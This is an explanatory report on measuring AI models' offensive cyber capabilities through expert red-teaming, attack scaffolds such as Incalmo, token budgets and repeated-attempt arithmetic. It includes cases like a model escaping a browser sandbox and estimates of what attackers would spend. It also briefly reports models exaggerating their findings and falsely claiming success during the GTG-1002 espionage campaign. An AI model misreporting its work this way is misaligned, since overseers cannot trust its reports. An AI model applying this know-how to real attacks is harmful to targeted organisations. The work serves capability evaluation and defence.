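Professionals can find things that neither scores nor novices reveal. In early 2026, Anthropic invited XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, to try Claude Mythos Preview before its release. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how ten experts from different parts of the company used it interactively in Claude Code and as the model behind XBOW's own agents.

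XBOW ran its usual benchmark of web applications with known flaws, which a model passes only by demonstrating a working exploit. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. The interactive testers had it examine XBOW's own code, where it found weaknesses worth fixing, and open-source programs. After a week they had "quite a few new vulnerabilities" to report to the makers. Mythos Preview also found real flaws in a protective layer of the Chromium browser, where earlier attempts had produced only false alarms.

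The experts also found that Mythos Preview tended to exaggerate the practical importance of its findings, and sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence didn't meet its criteria exactly. In a test of whether a script was safe to run on a customer's site, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Ziegler's team read its reasoning and found that it often followed the wording of the rules but missed their purpose. A count of captured flags would not have revealed this weakness, which matters in an unsupervised attack.

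XBOW also questioned how realistic its own tests are. All the flaws in its benchmark are visible in the code, yet models performed worse without the running website than without the code. Many real flaws come from how a company configures or combines its software, so a test that provides source code but no live site may be a poor measure of what an attacker who sees only the site could do. XBOW benefits from this conclusion because it sells tools for testing live sites, but it supports the claim by comparing the same models under both conditions.

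The scores also corrected the experts' impressions. Interactive users were very impressed, but the benchmarks showed that the model was only modestly better in some areas. It wasn't the best model on XBOW's tests when models were compared at equal estimated cost. An expert who sees a few striking successes may not notice how much they cost or how often a cheaper model would have done the same.

### When experts watch but don't help

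To test expert judgement, OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, the model it rated Critical, to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Unusually, OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check results, but could not give the model ideas or steer its research.

After 29 hours, Astra took control of a browser from outside its sandbox, the layer that normally contains an attack. The experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. An automatic grader might have recorded the first exploit as a full success, so the experts' knowledge of the target made the result more trustworthy. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

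These OpenAI runs found more than the outside tests in the same card. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also found several zero-days, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI doesn't explain why its results differed. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI's runs had internet access while Irregular's did not. Irregular's results alone would have made a much weaker case for a Critical rating.

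The test barred OpenAI's experts from helping Astra, so it measured autonomy and left out what Astra and a specialist could do together. OpenAI notes that people who search for flaws with AI normally direct it, share what they know and stop it from following dead ends. GTG-1002 relied on that kind of partnership.

### How far to trust an expert's verdict

When experts report that a model succeeded, they can usually show the exploit or the flaw, and the software's maker can confirm it, so their reputation and hours worked matter little. If they report that a model can't do something, there is nothing similar to check. Readers have to trust that the experts had enough time, good tools, a strong checkpoint and few refusals from the model, and system cards often omit these details. The red teamers' view of Sonnet 4.5 was a negative finding of this kind.

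A failed attempt by an experienced tester is more informative than a zero on a benchmark, because the tester can see why the model failed and whether the obstacle is small or fundamental. But a tester with a week and a standard command-line tool may not foresee what a motivated group could build over months. XBOW avoided part of this problem because it already had agents designed for hacking, which most testers would have to build first.

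Repeating an expert's work is also difficult. Two testers may ask different questions, and different people may test the next model. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, nobody can look for it again in the current version. XBOW's benchmark avoids this problem by freezing programs at the vulnerable version.

Red-team feedback can be scored. In the biological part of the Nova Premier evaluation, an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, gave the model 120 prompts, and three experts scored each answer blind, from 0 to 10, for accuracy, completeness and safety. Krishna and colleagues reported that the direct answers were highly accurate (8.7 on average) but less complete (6.6), and that the model refused 17% of the prompts. Amazon's hacking experts could have rated the model's malware and flaw reports in the same way, which would have given later testers scores to compare with their own.

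## Experiments that change the software around the model

Researchers can keep a model fixed and change its scaffold, the software around it, to measure part of what a tester with plain tools misses. If the score rises, the earlier test understated what someone could achieve with the model. It may also have understated the model's own ability, depending on what the new scaffold contributes.

### What each part of a scaffold adds

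The most basic scaffold passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the output. *InterCode* (2023), which turned 100 beginners' challenges into a popular CTF benchmark, explains that even this helps because people and AI agents usually need trial and error to solve such challenges. With feedback, a model can recover from small mistakes that would otherwise end the attack. In an experiment in *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), agents needed four tries to prepare a target machine. Early commands contained syntax errors and a later one failed for lack of permission, but each error message showed the agent what to change.

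Tools do work that a model does badly in text, such as long calculations or watching a program as it runs. Even a model that picks the right tool can fail if that tool isn't installed. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at which programs their agent tried to use and installed them in advance.

An agent's memory can hold too little or too much. Turtayev and colleagues started from an agent that saw only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each result, so it could lose a clue it had already found. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe a run in which 108 commands put 54,000 tokens into the model's context, with a single command adding more than 30,000 characters of file paths. They think such clutter makes it hard for a model to stick to a plan. A scaffold can instead store the facts in a database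 and let the model look them up as needed.

Dividing an attack into sub-tasks also means that the part of the system that plans the attack doesn't have to read the details of every command. The designer can use different methods for different sub-tasks, such as a strong model for planning and a cheap model or an ordinary program for the rest.

Finally, a scaffold can check the model's results. Models sometimes report success when they have failed, as Claude did when the GTG-1002 spies used it. If software tests each claim, the agent can discard false ones and keep working. This works unusually well for hacking, because a captured flag or a crashed program is easy to verify.

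### Early results on simple challenges

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, published an early example, Project Naptime, in June 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024) wrote that they wanted to reproduce the systematic approach of a human researcher. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*, Naptime includes a debugger, which shows what a program is doing when it crashes. Another component checks whether the model caused the required crash and lets the model abandon a task when it gets stuck.

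Meta had found that models were poor at exploiting flaws on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, and Project Zero tried Naptime on the same benchmark. Turtayev and colleagues report that scores rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold, and from 24% to 76% on more advanced memory flaws. They attribute the increases to the agent's design. However, they mention that Project Zero counted repeated attempts, and they don't say whether the same model produced both scores in each pair. The tools may therefore explain only part of the increase.

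Turtayev's team at Palisade Research tried something similar with InterCode's CTF challenges, which come from a practice platform for high-school students. Google DeepMind had reported that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81 challenges (29%). Palisade excluded 15 challenges that were broken or needed internet access or vision, and its best agent solved 81 of the remaining 85 (95%). Palisade puts this comparison first, but it combines the effects of the scaffold and the model, because Palisade used OpenAI's models.

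A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o throughout. With a basic scaffold, it solved 26 of the 85 challenges when given one attempt at each, and 43 when given ten. With Palisade's scaffold, it solved 79 when given five. Extra attempts can't explain the increase from 43 to 79, because GPT-4o had half as many with Palisade's scaffold.

The new scaffold used well-known methods. At each turn the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a command, a technique called ReAct, and at one point it wrote a plan. It also had more tools, longer memory, up to 30 turns instead of ten, and a feature that forced its commands into a valid format. In the 81-challenge version, a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote the plan.

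Palisade then changed one element at a time. Removing the format feature lowered the score from 81 to 73. Removing either the extra software packages or the planning step lowered it to 78, and limiting the agent to ten turns lowered it to 77. No single element accounts for most of the improvement, and each seems able to make up for the loss of another. The largest drop, to 71, came from replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini as the model that reasoned and acted. Even that agent did far better than the full GPT-4o with the basic scaffold.

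Two problems weaken the result somewhat. Palisade improved the agent over several weeks while watching its performance on the same challenges, so some of the changes may work better on those challenges than on others. The models had also probably seen part of the benchmark in training. When Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven looked simple enough to guess. Memorised answers would also have helped GPT-4o when it used the basic scaffold, so they are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

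Turtayev and colleagues write that their result contradicts earlier work suggesting that leading models could not do cybersecurity, and they cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o as an example. That claim goes further than their evidence, since high-school puzzles show little about real attacks. Their result is better evidence of what caused the gap in scores. Researchers had published ReAct in 2023, well before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the higher scores did not require a newer technique. At least on these challenges, the earlier results were low because of weak elicitation.

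### Attacks on whole networks

In a more demanding experiment, Singer and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University and one at Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Some were modelled on real breaches, such as the 2017 theft of data from Equifax, a US credit bureau. Each contained valuable files or machines for the attacker to capture.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in two set-ups. In the first, the model typed its own commands, guided by a prompt the researchers had written with an expert at a leading AI company. In the second, it used Incalmo, which lets the model choose among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and carries them out with conventional software written by people. Incalmo also records what the attacker has learned about the network, suggests possible routes through it, and maintains control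 of captured machines.

| Result over five attempts per network | Sonnet 4 with expert prompt | Sonnet 4 with Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Networks where it captured anything valuable | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Networks where it did so in all five attempts | 0 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Networks where it captured everything valuable | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. That excludes the cost of writing the software, but later users don't have to write it themselves because Singer and colleagues have published the code.

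Much of the difference comes from mistakes recorded in the logs of the model working alone. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of its tasks were irrelevant to the attack, such as trying to exploit services that had no flaw. It also used the wrong commands for many relevant tasks. One failed exploit could end a whole attack by keeping the model from reaching the machines behind the first one.

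With Incalmo, the choice of model mattered little. Singer and colleagues tested it with ten models on ten of the networks, and each model succeeded on six to nine. In the network based on Equifax, Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and older model, stole the data from every database with Incalmo, whereas Sonnet 4 had stolen a single file without it. When the researchers replaced the five broad tasks with 19 detailed ones, no model succeeded on any of the networks.

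It is debatable how much of this counts as the models' ability, because they did none of the detailed hacking in the main experiment. When Singer and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out all five kinds of task as well as plan the attack, it failed on all three networks they tried. When it took over only one kind of task, whether it could succeed on the same networks depended on which kind. Mamun and colleagues object that designs like Incalmo hide the low-level errors that most often stop an AI attacker in practice.

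The planning still contributed something. Caldera, an established attack tool with more than 1,000 possible actions and no language model, also largely failed on the ten networks, so good attack software wasn't enough alone, at least in Caldera's form. The 37 successes came from the model and software together. They are a reasonable measure of what an attacker with that software could do with Sonnet 4, though a poor one of the model's own hacking skill.

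Even that result has limits, because the networks had no defenders, all the flaws were publicly known, and the same team built the networks and the tool. Success also required capturing only one valuable item in one of five attempts, but a real company might notice the first failed attack and block the next four.

### Cheap improvements without expert help

Building Incalmo required security expertise. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could gain without expertise or a stronger model to learn from. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small model that anyone can download, with an existing scaffold for CTF challenges. The model solved an average of 58% of 36 InterCode challenges per attempt.

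The researchers then tried five ways to improve on this. Two only gave the agent more attempts or more turns. In the third, the model read the record of its last failure and rewrote its own instructions before trying again. In the fourth, the model proposed new workflows (the order in which the agent plans, reasons and uses tools), which the researchers tested on 54 practice challenges. Only the fifth changed the model itself, by training it on 33 of its own successful runs from the practice set.

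The third method, rewriting the instructions after each failure, worked best, outperforming simple repetition of the task. With eight hours on a single H100, a chip common in AI data centres, it raised performance by more than 40% relative to the starting score, for less than $36 in computing time. A 40% improvement on the starting score of 58% comes to about 81%, a modest gain of roughly eight easy puzzles out of 36.

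Part of the gain comes from retrying, because Wei and colleagues compared the chance of at least one success over several attempts with the average for a single attempt. They point out that retrying is realistic only if the attacker can start again from the same position. Someone who has copied a program to their own computer can attack it as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. An attacker who can't keep retrying has to improve the agent beforehand. Better workflows and extra training both helped, but they need much more computing time, and results were erratic during the search for workflows.

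The paper also compares how thoroughly earlier evaluations used the five methods. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini measured success over 12 attempts and Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 30, but according to Wei and colleagues, neither company tried the other four methods. The UK and US government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 also varied the number of turns. Rewriting the instructions after each failure takes one extra step by the model, so the extra computation is unlikely to explain why the cards don't include it. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least keep raising the number of attempts and turns until the score levels off, and show that it has.

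### Plans written by experts and by the models themselves

Mamun and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor, compared three ways of running the same newer models. The agents started with access to one machine on a Windows network of a kind many companies use, and had to reach a protected file. In the expert mode, a person gave the agent a fixed list of tasks and explained how to tell when each was complete. In the self-scaffolded mode, the agent wrote its own list. In the fully autonomous mode, the agent got only the goal and basic facts about its starting point, and had to explore the network before planning.

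The table gives the tasks completed in each mode. In the harder scenario, the agent had to pass through more machines and user accounts.

| Model | Scenario | Autonomous | Self-scaffolded | Expert plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Simpler | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Simpler | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | Simpler | 2 of 10 | 6 of 13 | 9 of 9 |
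| Gemini 3 Pro | Simpler | 4 of 11 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harder | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Harder | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | Harder | 3 of 16 | 2 of 15 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Harder | 3 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

An expert's plan usually helped, and in the harder scenario all four models completed their largest share of tasks with one. A plan could also save time and tokens. In the simpler scenario, Sonnet 4.5 finished the expert's list in 17 minutes with about 129,000 tokens, but spent 199 minutes and 1.25 million tokens working autonomously. In the harder scenario, however, it used more than twice as many tokens with the expert's plan as without it.

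The shares of tasks completed are not fully comparable, because an agent that writes its own list may include many easy steps and can finish most of them without reaching the goal. The counts understate the difference between the Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 runs. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks autonomously, but getting to the final target was among the four it failed. Opus 4.5 completed all of its 20 tasks except obtaining an administrator's password, and it read the protected file by another route.

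Each figure is also the best of several runs, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed. Another copy of the same model judged whether each task was complete, and the researchers report checking its judgments by hand only for the expert plans.

Besides organising the work, the expert's plan tells the agent which route through the network leads to the file, so the model no longer has to find one. The operators of GTG-1002 and their framework gave Claude similar help. Giving the model such a plan fairly tests what a skilled attacker could do with it, but a high score doesn't show that the model could have planned the attack.

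In both scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did better in the fully autonomous mode than with its own task list. The autonomous mode still included some scaffolding, because the software made the agent first build a structured map of machines, accounts and permissions. That map may have been more useful than a task list. The difference could also be luck, since only the best runs are available to compare.

### What developers concede

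Developers have acknowledged that their choice of scaffold affects their results, as Anthropic did when it tried to explain Claude Sonnet 4's higher score on CyberGym.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) warns more explicitly that its hacking tests "may underestimate capabilities" that richer software could bring out. The report covers a small programming model that Meta released for anyone to download. For these tests, Meta gave the model only a command line and Python. The model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges and took over none of ten practice machines from Hack The Box, with ten attempts at each.

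Meta used such a simple set-up so that it could compare its model with three others that were already freely available, all on the same basic scaffold. Its conclusion that the release added no significant risk beyond those models depends on their relative scores. A weak scaffold weakens this conclusion less than it would weaken a claim that a model can't do something. The comparison could still mislead if better software helped Meta's model more than the others. Singer and colleagues' results suggest that the opposite is at least as likely, since Incalmo narrowed the gap between strong and weak models.

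Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the score "a property of the harness as much as of the model". Reflection tested Beam, another freely downloadable model, on 50 private challenges from Irregular, with up to 1,000 commands for each. It used its own general-purpose harness, Mirror, which it had not tuned for security work. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones. It failed the only expert challenge and most of the challenges that required a long series of steps.

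Reflection accepted that a better harness would probably have raised these scores, but it kept its rating of Beam's effect on cyber risk as "Limited", which means no material change to the balance between attackers and defenders. It argued that success rates fell too steeply from medium to hard challenges for a better harness to change its overall assessment, and it thought the harness was unlikely to explain the failures on long tasks.

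A steep fall in performance on long, multi-step attacks can have more than one cause, which weakens Reflection's argument. Sonnet 4 also did very badly on such attacks until Singer and colleagues changed the software around it. Irregular's challenges may well require skills that Incalmo's ready-made attack programs couldn't supply, in which case Reflection would be right. But Reflection could have checked by rerunning the hard challenges with a harness designed for hacking. A different score wouldn't necessarily change the rating, which also rests on a comparison with similar models and on wider considerations, such as the benefits of an open release to defenders.

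The concession matters more for Beam and Meta's model than for a model that stays on a company's servers. Once people have downloaded a model, they can attach any scaffold written later, and the developer can't withdraw the model.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Most of the large effects come from experiments on models that are now old. If newer models can plan, remember and correct themselves without special software, a test with plain tools would miss less of what they can do, and the gap from this source would shrink.

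Some evidence supports this. Palisade's plain agent had already beaten EnIGMA, a more elaborate system with interactive tools. EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 InterCode challenges, although the two teams counted slightly different sets. Palisade also tried a complicated method that explored several solutions in parallel, and it did no better than the simpler agent. Sonnet 4.5's gains on Anthropic's cyber ranges are further evidence, because it made them with a plain command line and without Incalmo.

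But a model that no longer needs one kind of scaffold can still benefit from another. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* finds that publicly available models have become much more skilled but still depend on people to set high-level goals, coordinate work and correct errors. Scaffolds can do at least some of the coordination and correction. In Mamun and colleagues' harder scenario, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both completed a larger share of tasks with an expert's plan than without one. Even GPT-6 Astra had sub-agents in OpenAI's own tests.

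General-purpose products such as Claude Code and Codex now provide much of the software that researchers used to build around a model for each experiment. A model that seems to need no scaffold may already be using a good one supplied by the product. These products make it easier for developers to test models properly, but they give attackers the same starting point, and specialised software can still add to what they provide.

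The networks on which specialised software helps probably also change as models improve. Once a model can break into simple networks by itself, the software adds little there, but it may let the model succeed on harder ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the harder networks would have been the five ranges on which it failed. Without a second run using Incalmo or similar software, the card can't show how much of that failure came from the plain command line.

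## Experiments that change the budget and the number of attempts

Testers can also keep the model and its scaffold the same and change how long the model may work or how many attempts it gets. Raising these limits takes money but almost no security expertise, so if a small budget explains a low score, many attackers could get better results than the testers did. The UK's AISI published the main experiments on this in 2026.

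### Longer attempts at single challenges

Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed a result. Models failed to keep track of earlier steps or recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly cost more without improving the outcome. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this seemed to be changing with models released since November 2025.

AISI and Irregular each ran older and newer models on some of their private challenges with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each a round of acting and seeing the result. Because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffolds condensed earlier parts of the record during the run. AISI can't say exactly how much of the result came from the scaffold's design and how much from the models' own ability, but newer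 models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If S(B) is the success rate at budget B and a is the gain per doubling, then

S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + a × log₂(B / B₀).

Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings. The same increase again would bring the budget to about a billion tokens, at 20 times the cost, and would produce the same gain if the trend held.

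About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability. AISI considers its samples large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

### Attacks on two simulated networks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* evaluates seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. The larger range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network that the attacker has already entered. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. To get there, it must scout the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer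 software. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so it can measure progress even when a model never reaches the database. The smaller range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The last ten steps therefore contain more than half the work, so counting steps makes the models look closer to success than they were. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

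Models did much worse on the industrial range. The most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past three.

### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

In a later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the institute compared how long tasks take skilled people with how many tokens AI agents need for them. It used the cheapest successful run on each of 78 capture-the-flag challenges and 211 software tasks from METR. If T is the human working time, the tokens needed grow roughly as

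tokens ≈ c × T^α,

where c is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person a minute costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task costs millions, and a week-long task costs billions.

An agent capped at 2.5 million tokens can make a full attempt at a ten-minute task but will probably have to stop partway through a ten-hour one. If it runs out of tokens, it scores zero, just as an agent with no workable approach does. On The Last Ones, no model AISI tested finished the attack with less than 30 million tokens.

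The token cap also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. At an 80% success rate, AISI estimates that the best current models have a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. In that study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

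AISI's 14-hour figure is much less certain than the 2-hour one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in its suite of single challenges took people 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI also wrote in May that, without the 2.5-million cap, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate their horizons. There is still strong evidence that the horizon is well above 2 hours.

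Budget also can't be the only limit on models in long tasks. If it were, 20 times as many tokens would make the horizon 20 to 70 times as long, according to AISI's formula. The estimated horizon rose only sevenfold, although this may understate the increase because there were few long tasks.

AISI still uses the small cap to track progress because it keeps models comparable and their horizons measurable, but it says the cap understates what they can do. With that cap, it put Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. Other evaluators are often less clear about their limits. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources gave no token limit, though most of the 61 were about tests outside security.

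### Why newer models gain more from extra budget

One model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours when AISI increased the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. Older models gained less. Measured progress is also faster at the larger budget, with the trend in horizons about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

McFadyen and colleagues examined this with ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, giving each model five attempts at each. They separated three kinds of improvement:

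- *Reach* is the share of challenges a model solves in at least two attempts. Their fitted trend rises by about 49 percentage points from the oldest model, o3, to the newest, Claude Mythos Preview.
- *Reliability* is how often a model solves the challenges within its reach. It rises by about 22 points.
- *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens a model uses when it succeeds. The newest model needs about a quarter as many as the oldest.

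These results suggest that extra tokens help newer models more because those models are better at recovering from mistakes and can use the remaining tokens to try another route. A model that can't recover keeps pursuing a failed plan or repeating itself, so a larger budget helps it little. Newer models also use fewer tokens on the early stages, which leaves more for the difficult stages. All ten models were still improving on these challenges when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens.

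A developer that compares a new model with its predecessor at a small budget may therefore underestimate the improvement. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A tester can also spend a larger budget on more attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the formula given earlier, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, puts the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts at 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. A tester who made only one attempt would have a 98% chance of recording a failure.

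The same formula shows that a few failures are only weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with true success rate p fails five times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁵. At 95% confidence, five failures are consistent with any p for which this probability is at least 5%. The highest such p is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), which is also about 45%, by coincidence. A model that succeeds in almost half its attempts could therefore fail five times in a row through bad luck.

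| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if p is 2% | Highest p consistent with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 30 | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. If the scaffold lacks a necessary tool, every attempt fails for the same reason, and the tester learns hardly more from five failures than from one. An agent that learns from its earlier failures, as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, may do better than the formula predicts.

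Applying the formula to a benchmark average is also a mistake, because different success rates on individual challenges can produce the same average. Suppose a model scores 2% on 50 challenges. It might have a 2% chance on each, in which case it would solve almost half of them given 30 attempts at each. Or it might always solve one challenge and never any of the others, in which case it would still solve only one.

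Many short attempts can't always replace a long one. Thirty attempts at The Last Ones with 2.5 million tokens each would use 75 million in total, more than twice the smallest budget with which any model has finished it. But on AISI's evidence, all 30 would fail, because each would start from the beginning.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on benchmarks outside security. The closest to hacking is TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. With 10 million tokens in total, models solved an average of 66% of its tasks in one long attempt and 72% when the tokens were divided among ten attempts. At budgets below about 5 million, one long attempt was better. Newer models generally gained less from dividing the tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse that way even at 10 million. A tester who compensates for a low token cap with many attempts may therefore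 underestimate the newest models most.

### The budgets in the Sonnet 4.5 card

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes both single and repeated attempts on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Anthropic kept to the public benchmark's limit of $2 for the single attempt but relaxed it when the model had 30 attempts at each flaw. The accompanying blog post reports that the model reproduced 28.9% of flaws with one attempt and 66.7% with 30.

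The average attempt in the 30-attempt test cost $1.53, and the average successful attempt cost $0.81. Since the average cost stayed below $2 even with the looser limit, most of the increase probably came from making more attempts rather than longer ones.

These scores also show that the formula works badly on averages. Sonnet 4.5 failed to reproduce a third of the flaws in 30 attempts. If it had had a 28.9% chance on every flaw, 30 independent attempts would have reproduced more than 99.9% of them, so some flaws must have been much harder for the model than others. Similarly, on Cybench, the set of public capture-the-flag challenges, Sonnet 4.5 solved just over 80% of the 37 challenges with 30 attempts, which leaves up to seven that it never solved.

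Anthropic scored the 23 private challenges, which mattered most for its conclusion, less generously, reporting only the average for a single attempt. The near-zero performance at Expert level therefore doesn't rule out a small chance of success per attempt that would become substantial over 30 attempts. A true success rate of 2% on an Expert challenge would look much the same on the published chart as a rate of zero.

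On the cyber ranges, Anthropic gave each model five attempts per network. Sonnet 4.5 stole nothing on five of the networks. For any one of them, five failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%. But if the rate were that high on all five, 25 failures in 25 attempts would be very unlikely, so the average success rate across them could plausibly have been at most about 11%. That is low for a tester, but it could still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

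A larger token budget alone might not have helped Sonnet 4.5 much on long attacks. McFadyen and colleagues gave it up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones and found that its progress plateaued, which they define as growing by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the second half of the budget. With five runs of 32 steps each, one extra step in one run would have exceeded that rate, so apparently none of the runs got any further after 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think the model had reached the limit of its ability.

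This supports Anthropic's view that Sonnet 4.5 had a real weakness in long attacks without human help. It doesn't show that the weakness would remain with a better scaffold, because AISI used a simple one. And on the shorter capture-the-flag challenges, Sonnet 4.5's performance was still improving at 50 million tokens.

### What testers spend and what attackers could spend

Even the largest of these tests cost little per attempt. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Irregular's attempts cost from less than $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. McFadyen and colleagues list about $80 for The Last Ones. If that is the cost of one attempt, it comes to $4 for each of the 20 hours AISI estimates a human expert would need.

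Testing is expensive because testers repeat the work across many tasks and models. Five attempts at each of 71 challenges, at $10 per attempt, cost about $3,550 for one model. An attacker can spend the same amount on one target. Thirty attempts at a CyberGym flaw cost about $46, and thirty at a network like The Last Ones would cost about $2,400. A state intelligence service or a reasonably successful criminal group could easily afford either. Anthropic's $2 limit made its results comparable with other CyberGym scores, but it is a poor estimate of what such attackers would spend.

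Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and works 2% of the time, one success costs $500 on average. This measure also helps testers choose when to stop an attempt. Each success is very expensive if attempts are stopped so early that almost none succeed, but letting them run too long spends money on runs in which the model made a fatal mistake long before. On their difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success was lowest between these extremes, as expected. An attacker who wanted to save money could look for the same stopping point.

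Each doubling of the token budget costs twice as much as the last for about the same gain. At AISI's prices, an attempt with a billion tokens might cost between $200 and $1,200. That is still affordable for a valuable target, but no one has shown that the trend on cyber tasks continues that far.

Attackers are also constrained by the risk of detection, not just by money. A developer can notice thousands of suspicious requests and ban the account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines avoids that risk.

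### When more budget stops helping

On some tasks, extra budget hardly helps. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, increasing the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the performance of general-purpose agents also plateaued in longer runs. Running several attempts in parallel helped less than it could have, because agents were poor at recognising which attempt had succeeded.

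The second problem affects hacking less, because a model can usually check whether a program crashed or a password worked. AISI suggests that extra budget helps most where an agent can check its own work. In AISI's tests, the software also reported whether the model had completed the task. Success may be harder to judge in espionage, such as a search for valuable documents.

The more serious limit is that a failed attempt on a real network may trigger a response. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Allowing 30 attempts, as CyberGym does, is realistic for finding flaws in a copy of a program, but less realistic for breaking into a bank's network.

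A simple model shows how much detection matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the defenders notice and shut the attacker out with probability d. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

p / (p + d − pd).

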